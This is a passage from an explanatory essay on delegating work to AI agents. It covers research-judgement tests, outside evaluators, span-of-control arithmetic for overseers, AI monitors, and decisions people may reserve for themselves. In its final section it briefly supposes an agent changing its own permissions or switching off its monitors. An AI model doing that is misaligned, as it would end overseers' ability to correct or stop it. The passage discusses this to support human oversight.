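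Results also varied within the test. Fable 5 was right on 69 percent of the 74 pairs in which the proposals answered different research questions. If its overall score was 60 percent, it was right on only about four of the other 18, in which both proposals answered the same question. Baig and colleagues found some evidence that models judging such pairs give too much weight to how well each proposal answers the question and too little to whether the research is worth doing.

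One commenter on *TASTE* objected that neither side had a fair chance. By the commenter's rough estimate, the researchers spent ten minutes on each proposal, while Fable 5 used little computation and couldn't search the web. More effort might well raise both scores.

A deeper problem is that the test treats human preferences as the right answers. When an AI system disagreed with physicists about a calculation, the physicists could recheck their work and find their own mistake. There is no similar way to settle which research proposal is better, so a model with better judgement than the researchers would lose points for it. Such a model would probably still do better than chance, because the test includes only pairs for which researchers were confident and saw a clear difference. Before discussion and filtering, the researchers agreed only 53 percent of the time. Many real research decisions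 are probably closer to those unfiltered cases, where an overseer has almost no reliable answers to check a model against.

Some of the evidence is positive. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes an internal experiment in which Claude chose the next step at difficult points in real research sessions. Its choices matched the human researcher's judgement 51 percent of the time in November 2025 and 64 percent in April 2026. Choosing the next step in a project is a smaller decision than choosing the project, and a wrong step may take only hours to correct.

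Together, these results support letting an AI system choose among experiments that use few resources and that people can repeat or abandon, but not letting it decide which safety problems to work on or whether a safety argument is good enough to deploy a new model. OpenAI's current practice seems similar. Its *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the company's agents can carry out well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled person a few days, while people still set priorities, judge results and decide whether to deploy.

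#### What outsiders can check

Outsiders may be unable to check work that a company can check itself. METR had extensive access to Anthropic for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). It could publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. METR also says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. A regulator or customer who relies on the assessment has to trust METR's judgement of that evidence.

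Anthropic plans to have evaluators from several organisations work inside the company, with access comparable to its own risk teams'. If the evaluators independently reach the same conclusion, outsiders will have more reason to believe it, even without seeing the evidence.

### Matching authority to the task

*Intelligent AI Delegation*, by researchers at Google DeepMind, treats checkability as one of several properties of a task, along with how serious a failure would be and whether the result can be undone. An overseer can delegate tasks with easily verified results, such as mathematical proofs, even to an agent she doesn't trust, but for tasks that are hard to verify, such as open-ended research, she needs either a trusted agent or extensive oversight. Making financial trades, deleting databases and emailing outsiders call for tighter limits than writing drafts, because they are harder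 to undo.

This advice is sensible and agrees with the break-even formulas, but the paper gives no rule for weighing one dimension against another. It also treats verifiability and reversibility separately, although the second often depends on the first. Suppose an agent introduces a rounding error into the billing code. The company can undo the change in a minute, but only after somebody notices the error. If the error loses 1 per day and goes unnoticed for a year, the harm is 365, far more than the harm from an obvious mistake that loses the same amount per day and takes a week to repair. An overseer should therefore count an action as reversible only if she would find out in time that she needed to reverse it.

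The paper also points out that monitoring takes resources. For high-stakes work, close monitoring could make an AI agent more expensive than a human worker. This doesn't follow if the human's work is just as hard to check, but an overseer may have other reasons to trust a person, such as a long record or a professional licence they could lose.

#### How many agents one person can oversee

Managers have long debated their *span of control*, the number of people one manager can supervise effectively. *Intelligent AI Delegation* extends the question to AI agents, asking how many one expert can oversee without becoming too tired or missing too many errors. It gives no number, because the answer depends on the work, the stakes and the abilities of everyone involved.

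An overseer can supervise more agents if she reviews only the decisions that are hard to undo. Suppose each agent makes 40 decisions a day, two of them are hard to undo, and she needs 15 minutes to review a decision properly. If she reviews only those two, each agent takes half an hour of her day, so with six hours available she can oversee 12 agents. Reviewing all 40 would take ten hours, so she couldn't keep up with even one agent.

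Now suppose more capable agents do subtler work, so each review takes an hour and she can oversee only three of them. Their greater competence has reduced her span of control, even though each agent may make fewer mistakes. Making decisions easier to undo has the opposite effect. If reviews took 15 minutes and backups left each agent only one risky decision a day, she could oversee 24 agents.

AI monitors can extend an overseer's span much further, as Anthropic's figures show, but she then has to oversee the monitors. *Intelligent AI Delegation* also warns about long chains of agents. If each agent carries out any request that doesn't break an explicit rule, a small misunderstanding at the top can pass down the whole chain unquestioned. The paper recommends that agents stop and ask when a request is permitted but ambiguous, though answering their questions also takes up the overseer's time.

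### Decisions to keep whatever the agent's competence

Everything so far assumes that an overseer should delegate when the expected benefit is large enough. But many people think humans should keep some decisions for themselves, however good AI becomes. On 30 November 2026, the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on all nations to accept that humans must always retain control over AI systems (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026). He warned that AI might soon improve itself without human direction, in ways people can't fully understand or be sure of controlling.

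One argument for this principle applies however well AI performs. Competence helps an agent serve a goal, but it doesn't determine what the goal should be or who should choose it. Burnham said AI's future "must be shaped by elected governments serving the public". If citizens have a right to decide how their society is run, even a system that predicted their interests perfectly would have no right to decide for them.

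*Intelligent AI Delegation* also suggests that people may never choose to let agents make moral decisions unsupervised. It bases this on current agents being bad at such decisions, so the argument would lose its force if agents improved.

Some decisions would end the overseer's ability to take discretion back, such as letting an agent change its own permissions or switch off its monitors. A mistake in such a decision makes later mistakes permanent, so the harm is very large and the break-even probability is close to 1. Nobody can currently show that an agent meets that standard. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) quotes the AI Security Institute as saying that current safety methods have "significant limitations", and reports that there is no reliable proof they will work for more powerful systems.

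The usual reply is that refusing to delegate also does harm. Burnham's own announcement mentions better healthcare, good jobs and economic growth among the possible benefits of AI. OpenAI argues that automated research could help solve alignment and build defences against dangerous AI, so people who refuse it might end up less safe. But it also says that whether to proceed must depend on preserving human control and on informed democratic choices, and it doesn't conclude that faster automation is always better.

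The reply is strong when the reserved decisions are numerous or technical. If people have to approve thousands of actions they don't understand, they lose much of the benefit and their control is only nominal. But Burnham's principle doesn't require this. The first of the announcement's four safeguards is that AI does what people want, and that people can tell when it is going wrong and step in. An overseer can meet that standard without making every decision if she can check enough of the work.

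The reply is weaker against having the overseer reserve the few decisions that would give up control permanently. An overseer who refuses today loses a day's benefit and can change her mind tomorrow, but she can't get back the power to intervene once she gives it up. Refusal isn't always so easy to reverse, though. If attackers break into the company's network at night, an agent could disconnect the affected servers within seconds, while waiting an hour for a person could let the attackers copy everything. The overseer can still keep the important decision by deciding in advance which servers the agent may disconnect, for how long, and who can reconnect them.
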